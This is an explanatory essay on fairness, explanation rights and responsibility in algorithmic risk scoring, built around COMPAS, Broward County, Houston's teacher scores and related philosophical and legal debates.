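According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Hu (2025) objects that an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for every group a person belongs to, so it does not mean the same thing for everyone. For example, ProPublica estimated that 61.2 per cent of men with a high COMPAS rating reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women. A rating that meant about the same for Black and white defendants therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Calibration by race can still be useful, but anyone who relies on it has to explain why race is the comparison that matters.

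### Error ratios and relative burden

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) proposes a different use for error rates. Anyone who sets a cut-off has to decide how bad it is to detain a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one. Fairness requires weighing these mistakes the same way for every race, and the ratio of false positives to false negatives may show whether a court is doing so. In Broward County, there were about 1.5 false positives for each false negative among Black defendants and about 0.76 among white defendants. The county seems to have been more worried about releasing dangerous Black people than dangerous white people.

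The ratio cannot prove this, because it also depends on base rates. In the two-group example, the tool's labels mean the same in both groups, but the ratio is 6 to 1 in Group A and 2 to 3 in Group B. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King (2025) likewise treat them as initial evidence that a decision-maker does not care equally about both groups.

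An unequal ratio seems best used as a reason for a county to check whether its questions predict less well for one group and whether better information would reduce the mistakes. Hellman notes that greater accuracy would lessen the unfairness, and argues that American law leaves more room to use race to improve accuracy than designers assume. For instance, a score might give less weight to minor arrests in a group that the police stop more often.

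Rubel and colleagues distinguish formal fairness, the equal and impartial application of a rule, from substantive fairness, which depends on whether the outcome respects the moral reasons that apply. A delicatessen that serves customers strictly by ticket number is formally fair, even if some cannot stand in line. A tool can likewise satisfy any of these statistical measures while ignoring something that matters morally. Rubel and colleagues therefore choose none of the measures and ask instead about relative burden, in particular whether a tool's mistakes add to a disadvantage that a group already has.

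Gaps in error rates can be the same size but differ greatly in how objectionable they are, as a comparison of age and race shows. Young people reoffend more than old people, so a calibrated tool will usually have a higher false positive rate for 20-year-olds than for 60-year-olds. Young defendants may object to this on other grounds, but everyone who lives long enough is in both groups at some point. Black defendants do not later move into the group with the lower false positive rate, and the burden of their higher rate adds to discrimination in policing, housing and work.

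Relative burden gives less precise guidance than a statistical rule. It does not settle whether a county should miss 343 reoffenders, whose victims may be disadvantaged too, to spare 229 harmless people. Relative burden also depends on what officials do with the score. If a high-risk label brought job training instead of detention, the 300 harmless people in Group A would receive help they did not need, and the 150 reoffenders in Group B who missed out would have the stronger complaint. The legal scholar Mayson argues that officials should respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible.

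### Arrests and offences

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute counted new arrests, but a court that wants to prevent crime is interested in new offences. Suppose that 40 per cent of each of two groups commit another crime. If the police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in the first group and half in the second, the recorded base rates will be 30 and 20 per cent. An analyst who has only the arrest records will wrongly conclude that the first group is more dangerous.

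A score calibrated to arrests would then conceal a bias. Among people whose score corresponds to a 30 per cent chance of arrest, the real chance of offending would be 40 per cent in the heavily policed group and 60 per cent in the other. A court that treated people with equal scores alike would be harsher on the heavily policed group for the same real risk. The biased arrest records can also influence where the police patrol next.

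ProPublica's figures are also uncertain because the police do not solve every crime. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that the police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Some of the 1,154 people whom ProPublica counted as false positives probably did reoffend without getting caught. If the police catch offenders of different races at different rates, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the published one.

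One response is to predict only arrests for violent crime, because people regard those records as less biased, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This would not have solved the problem in Broward County. ProPublica found that Black defendants were also twice as likely as white ones to get a false higher-risk rating for violence, and that only 20 per cent of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime did so. Better records may reduce the distortion from policing, but groups could still have different base rates because of poverty or past discrimination. Mayson accepts that some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and concludes that such risks cannot justify state coercion.

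### The same arithmetic for judges

Kleinberg and colleagues state that their result also holds for scores from human decision-makers. Suppose a judge who has never seen a risk score detains everyone she thinks is dangerous. If, in each group, 60 per cent of the people she detains would have reoffended and 20 per cent of those she releases do, she will detain 60 per cent of the harmless people in Group A and 14 per cent of those in Group B. She could be impartial and still produce this gap, so a harmless member of Group A would have the same complaint about unequal odds against her as against the software. If she were also prejudiced, and detained members of Group A at a lower risk than members of Group B, she would widen the gap.

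A judge can discount early arrests on a heavily policed street, but a county can also remove minor arrests from its risk assessment form, and outsiders can check the form's results. ProPublica could count COMPAS's mistakes because the county had recorded a score for each defendant and Florida has strong open-records laws. Outsiders can't audit a judge's estimates in the same way if she keeps them to herself. Only studies of judges' decisions can show whether they widen or narrow racial gaps when they can overrule a score.

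## The right to an explanation and to challenge a decision

ProPublica's error rates show how often COMPAS was wrong about groups of people in Broward County, but they can't tell any one defendant whether it was wrong about him. To find that out and do something about it, he might have a claim to four things:

- notice that an algorithm played a part in the decision
- the general rule, meaning which facts count and how much
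- the reasons in his own case, meaning which facts about him led to the result
- a way to correct errors

People often get an explanation for a decision without an effective way to challenge it. *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes the case of Catherine Taylor of Arkansas. The Red Cross turned her down for a job after the screening company ChoicePoint confused her with a Catherine Taylor in Illinois who had faced a drug charge. She learned the reason from her rejection letter, but ChoicePoint said it could not alter the sources of its data, so its next instant report would repeat the mistake. She later found at least ten other companies with false reports about her.

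In 2015 an accident left Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and she wanted him to move into her apartment. The building's manager screened him with CrimSAFE, a product of the company CoreLogic. It reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no details, even to the manager, who turned Mikhail away. He had never been convicted of a crime, but his mother couldn't dispute the record because she didn't know what it was supposed to contain.

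### Secrecy and complexity

CrimSAFE only checked whether a person's criminal records met the landlord's criteria. Anyone could have understood the result if CoreLogic had passed on the record, but it didn't, so the system was opaque. Northpointe's formula for COMPAS is also a commercial secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is complicated. Disclosure would solve this problem, and it need not be public. A court could let a defendant's expert examine the formula and order the expert to keep it confidential.

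Other systems are opaque because they are complex. A neural network makes predictions using a very large number of numerical weights learned from data. Publishing the weights would not tell a defendant why the network rated him high risk, and its designers might not know either. The county could use a simpler model instead. Engineers can also build a simple set of rules that imitates the network and test how often the two agree on new cases, but the rules may be wrong about the cases where they disagree.

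If a company refuses to explain its model because the model is secret, a court can weigh the company's financial interest against the defendant's liberty. If nobody understands the model, the company has no explanation to give, and the court has to decide whether to use the tool at all.

### Finding a clerical error

Dean, the 22-year-old warehouse worker in the imaginary county, scored 6 on its ten-point form. Suppose that high risk starts at 7 and that a clerk wrongly records that Dean was unemployed when he was arrested. The error raises his score to 7 and makes him high risk.

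Mistakes like this can easily happen with COMPAS. The software uses public criminal records and a 137-question survey, which the defendant or an interviewer fills in (Freeman, 2016, *Algorithmic Injustice*). The interviewer might mishear an answer, or someone might copy a conviction from the wrong person's file.

Dean's chance of finding the mistake depends on what the county tells him:

| What Dean knows | What he can work out |
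| --- | --- |
| An algorithm rated him | There is something to ask about |
| The rule, and that he is high risk | His true answers add up to 6, so someone has made a mistake |
| His recorded answers, but not the rule | The answer about his job is wrong, but it may not matter |
| The rule and his recorded answers | The wrong answer made him high risk |

The law professor Danielle Citron pointed out in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing* that Loomis was in the third position. Someone in that position cannot detect a mistake in the calculation either. If the clerk had recorded Dean's job correctly but the software had added two points for his neighbourhood instead of one, the total would be wrong even though every recorded answer was true.

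Once Dean finds the mistake, someone needs the authority to correct it and recalculate the score, preferably before the hearing. Houston's teachers could not get their scores corrected promptly even if they found an error.

### Information for acting and understanding

Rubel and colleagues base their argument for a right to information on autonomy:

1. Respecting people's autonomy requires not denying them, without good enough reason, what they need to live by their own values.
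2. People need information to do this, both to act on their values and to understand important parts of their lives.
3. Some institutions use algorithms that greatly affect people's lives and keep this information from them.
4. These institutions therefore owe people the information, unless they have a good enough reason to withhold it.

A person has a claim to information for acting only if a system has restricted what she can do, it affects a significant part of her life, and the information would help her correct or reduce its effects. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors and is presented as judging people on things they are responsible for. Taylor's case meets all of these conditions. She also has a claim to correct the false record, which Rubel and colleagues treat as a separate principle because knowing about an error doesn't remove it.

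People have a claim to information for understanding whenever the stakes are high. By the time Arroyo learned why the manager had refused her son, it was too late to do anything useful, but she still had an interest in knowing that an automated check had caused the refusal and had ignored his condition. Because the claim is so broad, Rubel and colleagues limit what it covers. Arroyo needs to know the most morally important facts, which may not include technical details, but she has no claim to CoreLogic's business plans.

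One objection is that most people will never use the information. Rubel and colleagues reply that few patients refuse treatment after hearing about its risks, yet doctors still have to tell them. They accept that people have a weaker claim to information that is expensive to provide or would not help them much.

### Information for dealing with institutions

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from people's relationship with institutions they can't avoid. Her argument has five steps:

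1. People have a right to a protection if it is necessary to secure an important and widespread interest against a standing threat, at a tolerable cost.
2. People have such an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning their lives around them, and challenging mistakes or unfair decisions.
3. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies threaten this interest.
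4. People need explanations to protect it.
5. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

The second step matters most because it explains why the right applies to courts and welfare offices but not to every organisation that makes choices. People cannot opt out of criminal law, and a court punishes them fairly only if they could have known how to avoid punishment. To influence the rules, a person also needs an explanation before anyone scores her. American agencies already publish proposed rules with reasons and invite comments. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, notes that the debate about algorithms has mostly concerned explanations to the person affected by a decision, and that some scholars criticise this focus.

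Vredenburgh defends the fourth step with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skilled jobs he was qualified for and was rejected every time. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known that it could support a complaint. They would have needed to know why the employer thought the test was relevant.

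In her view, institutions owe people a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, along with free experts to help them use it. When Indiana automated welfare applications, people received notices that read only "failure to cooperate". Before that, they could call a caseworker, who would tell them which document or signature was missing.

The two arguments differ most clearly when the person affected can no longer change anything. Rubel and colleagues can say that Arroyo is owed an explanation so that she can understand what happened. On Vredenburgh's account, an explanation would have to help Arroyo challenge the manager or influence the rules, and Vredenburgh acknowledges that an explanation cannot overturn a decision without an appeals process. Rubel and colleagues are more convincing about this case, because Arroyo's interest in knowing why she couldn't care for her son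 at home doesn't seem to depend on whether she could appeal. But Vredenburgh's argument gives better guidance about which institutions must explain themselves.

### A double standard

The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues worry that we demand more of algorithms than of people. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and she may construct her stated reasons after making up her mind. Judge Horne explained seventeen months later that COMPAS had made no difference to Loomis's sentence. If we accept explanations like this from judges, it is hard to see why software must meet a stricter standard.

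Stated reasons can be useful even if they weren't the real cause of a decision. If a judge says she detained Dean because he had no job, he can show her his payslip. That removes the stated basis for her decision, whatever her real motive was. Vredenburgh asks for explanations of this kind from human bureaucracies too, so her argument avoids the double standard.

A plausible story about an algorithm isn't good enough if it leaves out the fact that determined the result, because Dean can't challenge a fact he hasn't been told. The county can easily give him the calculation from a points form, whereas a judge may not know her own motives. Rubel and colleagues add that we understand other people's failings better than those of algorithms. Most people know that a tired official can be careless, but they may not suspect that a database has merged the records of two women because they share a name.

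In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) also object to singling out automated decisions. They argue that in most cases a right to an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what we want from it. Sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a general right.

Dean's case partly supports them. He could find the clerk's mistake by checking his recorded answers, and an auditor could find a mistake in the calculation by running it again. But an auditor would not know that Dean has a job, so a right to see and correct one's own data is harder to replace than a right to an explanation. The rule still helps, because a defendant with 137 answers can use it to see which ones are worth disputing.

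We also can't always rely on officials to ask for explanations on people's behalf. In a loan experiment described by Harvard D3, participants avoided explanations that might have made them confront discrimination and their own pursuit of profit. When researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, financial incentives had almost no effect on whether participants avoided explanations.

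### Explanations that mislead

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different result. Rubel and colleagues like these explanations because they are easy to understand and produce, and because they reveal little about the formula behind the decision. But they warn that such explanations will not always be enough.

With the false entry, Dean has 7 points and needs to lose one to be rated low risk. Having a job, not having a brother in prison, or living in another neighbourhood would each have been enough. The county could truthfully tell him that he would have been low risk if he lived elsewhere, and he would never learn that its record of his employment was wrong. The explanation is also poor advice, because he might lose his job if he moved.

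Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, group counterfactual explanations with the "principal reasons" that American lenders give, because both highlight only a few features of a decision. An institution that chooses which features to highlight can pick the ones least likely to cause trouble. The county could prevent this by giving Dean every fact that counted against him, which would take six lines on its form.

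That solution doesn't work for a neural network, because a simplified explanation of it may be wrong about a particular person. Vredenburgh would sometimes prohibit such systems. When the stakes are high and a decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, she thinks they must be able to understand how to comply with the rules. She allows more approximate explanations when an institution distributes benefits. The stricter standard seems right for sentencing, where a defendant who receives a false explanation may be worse off than one who knows he has none.

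### Gaming the rules

People who know the rules might change their answers without changing their behaviour. This is a bigger problem for some questions than others. Dean cannot change his age or his first arrest, and a payslip can prove that he has a job. If a defendant finds work because it lowers his score, the county has no reason to object, as long as having a job reduces crime.

Vredenburgh thinks institutions can reduce gaming by telling people what produces the desired outcome. If a ranking rewards universities for their recreational facilities, universities may build gyms without improving students' welfare. Telling them what does improve welfare would give them a reason to do that instead. But they could still build gyms to raise their ranking if gyms still counted towards it.

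Some COMPAS questions ask how strongly a person agrees with a statement, and defendants could easily fake those answers. Freeman reports that Northpointe uses three tests to flag the 5 to 10 per cent of people whose answers look suspicious, so secrecy isn't its only protection against faking. The risk of faking might justify keeping a few weights confidential before the survey, but it doesn't justify hiding a defendant's recorded answers from him afterwards.

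### Accuracy or reasons

The philosophers Cordasco and Véliz argue in a 2026 article that detailed explanations can make decisions worse. In some settings, decision-makers cannot state the right criteria in advance and have to discover them. An employer might recognise a promising candidate without being able to give reasons that others could check. If she has to ignore whatever she cannot explain, she will sometimes choose a worse candidate. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that people's interest in advocating for themselves cannot by itself support a general right to detailed explanations, though legality, fairness or trust may require them in particular cases.

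This is a good objection to requiring detailed reasons for every hiring decision. It is less convincing for sentencing or welfare, because the law is supposed to state in advance what leads to prison or entitles someone to support.

Accuracy also depends on what happens after the first decision. Suppose a welfare office wrongly refuses 30 of every 1,000 eligible people with a simple rule, and 25 with an opaque model. If people who can see the simple rule successfully appeal ten of its mistakes, while only two appeals succeed against the model, 20 wrong refusals remain under the rule and 23 under the model, so the rule is more accurate overall. If the model wrongly refused only ten people, it would be more accurate even without any successful appeals, and the case for the simple rule would have to rest on something other than accuracy.

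Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, proposes using opaque models in a supporting role, so that a person can still explain the decision. This works only if that person has her own reasons for the decision. If she just approves the model's score, her explanation will leave out what decided the case.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to see the data organisations hold about them and to have mistakes corrected. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects rests solely on automated processing (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR*). No article is titled "right to explanation", and scholars disagreed about whether the regulation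 contained one. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, argued that the right was real.

The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit as too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

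The court thus approved a form of counterfactual explanation, which has the weakness that Dean's case illustrates. A person who also uses her right to see her data is more likely to find an error.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It covers significant adverse decisions that rely on certain systems the Act classifies as high-risk. People affected can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, people probably can't rely on it before then.

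The United States has no general federal right to an explanation. The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates background checks, but according to Rubel and colleagues, it lets reporting companies avoid notifying people if they maintain strict procedures to keep their information complete and up to date. Some companies deny that the law applies to them. Credit law is stricter and requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons. Under *Loomis*, a Wisconsin court can consider a risk score even if it cannot tell the defendant how the formula weighed his answers.

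## Who is responsible when an algorithm contributes to a decision

Publishing Northpointe's formula would not have settled who had to justify using it on Loomis. The company wrote the formula, the corrections department adopted the tool, an agent attached the scores to the presentence report, and a judge cited them. Each could say the others were responsible.

People often confuse three problems that arise when an algorithm contributes to a decision. First, the algorithm may cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Second, an institution that is responsible may use the algorithm to obscure its own responsibility. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call this agency laundering in *The Responsibilities of Agents*. Third, people may blame an employee who had little control over the outcome. Madeleine Elish, who studies automated systems, calls such an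 employee a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

### The drunken captain

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. A court convicts him of criminal negligence, and his employer has to pay for the losses. The captain has role responsibility because keeping the ship safe is his job. He has causal responsibility because his drinking is a key reason for the wreck. He also has capacity responsibility if he could control his actions and had access to the relevant facts. If he drank because of severe clinical anxiety, he still caused the wreck, but he may have lacked this capacity.

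Rubel and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if all three conditions are met. A risk score can meet only one of them, because it can help explain why a judge detained someone. Software has no capacity for moral responsibility, so it can't take over the judge's responsibility.

They follow the philosophers Angela Smith and Marina Oshana in holding that to be responsible is to be answerable. Other people can properly ask a responsible person for her reasons and intentions, and she should be able to give them. A person can be answerable without being to blame, as when a judge has excellent reasons for a sentence.

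### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn would leave some harms with nobody to answer for them. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they have enough control over it, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose what to do.
2. With ordinary machines, control passes from the maker to the user through the operating instructions, which tell the user what to expect. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
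3. Some machines change their own rules while they are in use, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what they will do.
4. People often cannot supervise these machines, because the machines work too fast, have more information than the supervisor, or stand in for an expert who isn't there.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of what these machines do, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for it.

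One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually perform well on average, but a system that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes on the way. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. Matthias thinks we cannot do without learning machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control, so we have to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

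The argument doesn't apply to every algorithm that nobody can explain. The imaginary county's risk form stays the same until an official changes it. Houston's scores were opaque because SAS kept its software secret.

Even for machines that do learn, the third step proves less than it seems to. The maker of the robot dog can predict that a heavy toy that keeps changing how it runs may knock over a child, even though it can't predict which child. Rubel and colleagues therefore look at a wider range of actions, including how the maker tested the toy and why the company decided to sell it. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a dangerous lift without proper warnings, but considers this a separate point.

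Whom to blame for the accident is a separate question from who must answer for it. Suppose the company tests the robot thoroughly, fixes every fault it finds and prints a clear warning, but the robot then injures a child in a way that no test had revealed. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. The company still owes the parents an explanation of what it tested and why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable, and it can give one even though it did not control the robot at the time. Matthias's control condition is therefore plausible for blame but much less so for answerability.

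In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) say that Matthias describes a gap in culpability, or blameworthiness, and that there are three others. A gap in moral accountability occurs when, for example, a doctor relies on a diagnostic system she doesn't understand and so may be unable to explain her diagnosis to a patient. A gap in public accountability occurs when a government agency shifts discretion from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whom citizens cannot question. A gap in active responsibility occurs when engineers or managers do not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

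These gaps can all arise without a machine that learns. Large organisations already had what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. That problem describes courts and school districts better than Matthias's argument does.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Simpson and Müller accept that no one will be to blame for some accidents involving AI, but they see nothing new in this. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we still build them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people know what reasonable precautions are for bridges but are still arguing about what they are for AI. They also worry that designers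 and users who can always excuse themselves will have less incentive to prevent harm, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are good for us. Some moral choices are tragic, and responsibility for them is a heavy burden. Handing such a choice to a machine can relieve people of that burden with less harm than other kinds of delegation, but only if we accept that nobody is then responsible for it. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator might well be grateful for this. But somebody at the hospital chose the software, and the families can still ask that person why it ranks patients as it does. Danaher's argument also doesn't apply well to sentencing. A judge may find it painful to send people to prison, but relieving her of responsibility would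 deprive the defendant of the person who should answer to him.

Nyholm and Lang, writing with a colleague about opaque medical AI, believe responsibility gaps are real and create serious moral problems. They propose that the people involved voluntarily take some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. A conscientious hospital might do this, but a company that expects a lawsuit probably would not, so it is safer to assign this responsibility before anyone installs the system.

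More recently, Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in advanced technology. Behind the dispute is an older question of whether people are responsible because it is appropriate to resent or admire them for what they do, or whether, as Oshana holds, resentment is appropriate only if they are already responsible. Someone who starts from resentment will notice a gap whenever a harm makes us angry and no one is a suitable target. Starting from answerability leads us to ask who decided to use the machine, and there is nearly always such a person.

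### Laundering agency through a committee

An institution can also claim a gap in responsibility that doesn't exist. Rubel and colleagues say the toy maker would be laundering its agency if it excused itself by claiming that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the injury.

Facebook gave an excuse of this kind in 2017, after ProPublica's reporters found they could aim advertisements at a category of users called "Jew hater". The category had more than 2,200 members, and Facebook's system suggested other categories to enlarge the audience. The company explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users wrote in their profiles, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said it had "never intended or anticipated" this use. Rubel and colleagues do not doubt this. But Facebook had chosen to sell advertising with very little human supervision, and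 it owed people an explanation of that choice.

Agency laundering doesn't require a computer. In their main example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish phlogiston studies, a field he considers unimportant. He has the authority to do it himself but wants to avoid the anger of the people who teach it, so he gives the decision to a committee of colleagues who he knows will vote for abolition. His case meets all five of their conditions:

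1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of decisions. The chair is in charge of the curriculum.
2. The agent gives some process, person or body a causal part in those decisions. The field would not disappear without the committee's vote.
3. The agent presents that process as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability. By forming a committee, the chair implies that it will weigh the evidence fairly.
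4. The agent thereby obscures how much it caused the outcome itself. The committee seems to have made the decision, although the chair arranged the result.
5. The agent therefore fails to account properly for what happened. When the phlogiston scholars complain, the chair tells them that the committee decided, and they never hear his reasons.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Suppose the chair also wants to abolish the field and knows that any committee will agree with him, but he appoints one because he believes departments should govern themselves democratically. He then has to explain only why he delegated the decision, and he can do so truthfully. An agency is in a similar position if it adopts a risk assessment because its staff's judgements were arbitrary, and openly admits the tool's biases.

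#### Houston's school district

Rubel and colleagues conclude that Houston's school district laundered its agency when it used scores from EVAAS, a value-added model, to remove teachers. The district was responsible for hiring and firing, used the model in both, and defended it as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. They argue that the district's emphasis on pupils' progress obscured that it was firing teachers over results they were not responsible for. The district also told the teachers that they were ineffective, which Rubel and colleagues think was probably untrue given the model's flaws.

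The verdict seems right, but the last part of the argument is too strong. Even noisy scores mostly pick out below-average teachers, as the worked example of 1,000 teachers showed. In any case, giving a mistaken reason isn't laundering. A doctor who sincerely gives a wrong diagnosis has made an error but hasn't hidden her part in it.

The district called the score one factor among others, but it also set targets for removing low-scoring teachers. If a teacher asked why she was losing her job, a hearing officer could cite her score, but the district could not explain why the score was low. It could tell her only that the company SAS had calculated it, so she would never reach anyone who could defend the score.

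#### The judge who may be wrong about his reasons

Rubel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about *Loomis*. They note that the trial judge, Horne, gave his own reasons for the sentence, based on Loomis's conduct and record. They also point to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's rules on risk scores, which require judges to give independent reasons for a sentence, so a judge cannot tell a defendant that the computer decided.

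However, the supreme court announced the rules nearly three years after Horne sentenced Loomis, so they could only help later judges avoid laundering. To judge whether Horne avoided it, we have to rely on his own account, including his later statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

A judge who says that a risk score did not affect a sentence may be sincere but mistaken. Suppose a judge would have given a burglar four years, but gives him six after reading a high risk score. She honestly believes that the crime and his criminal record account for all six years, and her written reasons mention nothing else. If he later proves that the score was wrong, he cannot use that to challenge the extra two years, because according to her reasons the score had no effect.

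Rubel and colleagues accept that Horne may have been confabulating, meaning that he unknowingly gave his own reasons for a conclusion that came from the score. They point out that his reasons would then be obscuring the software's part in the decision, not the reverse. On their definition this is not agency laundering, because their fourth condition is about an agent who hides its own causal role. But the burglar, like the Houston teachers, would still have lost the chance to hear and answer the real reason. The supreme court's rule may make this more common, since it gives judges an incentive to present every score as confirming what they already thought.

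Horne also could not have explained the score if Loomis had asked, because the formula was secret. Rubel and colleagues are right that Horne did not hide behind COMPAS, because he took responsibility for the sentence and publicly gave his reasons. But a judge can do all this and still not know why she chose the sentence she did. Courts could partly test for this by having judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the score. If a sentence then goes from four years to six, the defendant will at least know to ask about the increase.

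### Humans who take the blame

The county could respond to these problems by putting a human in the loop, a person who must approve or may override each result. Suppose it hires an officer to approve every risk rating before a defendant goes to jail to await trial. She has 120 files to review in an eight-hour day, or four minutes for each. She sees the score but not the six answers used to calculate it, and she has to write to her supervisor whenever she disagrees.

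One of the files is Dean's, and it still contains the clerk's mistake about his job, which raised his score to 7, a high-risk rating. The officer approves the rating. Dean spends three weeks in jail and loses his job. When his lawyer complains, the county replies that a trained officer reviewed the case.

She played a causal part, because Dean would not have gone to jail without her approval. But she had neither the information nor the time to find the mistake, so she lacked the capacity that moral responsibility requires. Rubel and colleagues summarise Elish as arguing that people wrongly hold workers in this position responsible, which protects the larger system from criticism. They also cite Ben Wagner, who describes systems in which humans have responsibility but little agency, because they have too little time or training, or repetition has made them less attentive.

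The county's reply also meets all five conditions for agency laundering, with the officer in place of the committee. The county is responsible for whom it detains, gave her a causal role in the decision, and presents her as an independent check. This draws attention away from the officials who designed the form, set her workload and decided what she could see, so a human in the loop can hide responsibility just as software can. Dean's lawyer can question the officer, but she can only tell him that the score was 7.

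If the officer had seen Dean's payslip and approved the rating anyway, she would deserve some of the blame. Many workers have less influence than she does. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) point out that employees usually keep final responsibility for decisions they make with an algorithm's support, although most have no say in whether or how to use it. Managers expect them to work faster than before and also to check suggestions they may only partly understand.

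### Whom people blame

An institution gains more from blaming its software if the public is willing to blame software too. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) tested whether people are willing to do so with two online experiments on bail decisions in the United States. They used data on 100 real defendants from ProPublica's Broward County dataset and turned COMPAS scores into recommendations, granting bail for scores of 1 to 5 and denying it for 6 to 10.

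Each participant read about eight defendants. Half of the cases involved an AI program and half a human. Participants learned the recommendation or decision and whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend. They rated how much they agreed with statements about the program or the human, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). In one experiment, with 200 participants, the program or human advised a judge, who always followed the advice. In the other, with 194 participants, the program or human made the decision. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for humans than for AI programs, with an asterisk where the difference was statistically significant.

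| Statement about the human or the program | When advising | When deciding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the authority to do this | 0.75* | 0.89* |
| Has the skills to do this | 0.65* | 0.80* |
| Has this as its task | 0.33* | 0.28* |
| Should ensure that it happens | 0.28* | 0.21* |
| Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17* | −0.02 |
| Caused the outcome | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Deserves blame | 0.11 | 0.03 |
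| Should compensate those harmed | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Deserves praise | 0.13 | 0.46* |

Participants thought that humans had much more authority and skill than AI programs, but they blamed the two about equally, and neither very strongly. Blame and compensation got the lowest ratings of all. Participants agreed most that whoever gave the advice or made the decision should justify it, and they expected this of an AI program that decided alone as much as of a human judge. A program can list the factors behind a score, but it cannot justify the decision to use it, so a court that took this public demand seriously would have to make a person responsible for that justification.

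The experiments cannot show whether using software shields people from blame. In the advice experiment, participants rated only the adviser, not the judge who followed the advice, so we don't know whether they blamed her less when the advice came from a program. No one rated the court that adopted the program or the company that sold it, either. The participants were also younger and considerably more liberal than Americans in general.

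Participants also gave higher blame ratings when the adviser or decision-maker favoured granting bail rather than denying it. If the public judges real officials this way, an official who releases someone against a high score takes a personal risk that one who follows the score avoids. Dean's officer would then have another reason to approve his rating.

### A person who can give the real reasons

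If being responsible for a decision means being able to answer for it, then every algorithm that affects people's liberty or livelihood should have a named person who can say why the institution uses it, how often it goes wrong, and why those mistakes are acceptable. Someone, not necessarily the same person, must also be able to explain the result in each case. For example, the head of the county's pretrial service can defend the form, and a clerk can show Dean the six lines that make up his score. When a model is too complex for anyone to explain its results, nobody can meet this second requirement.

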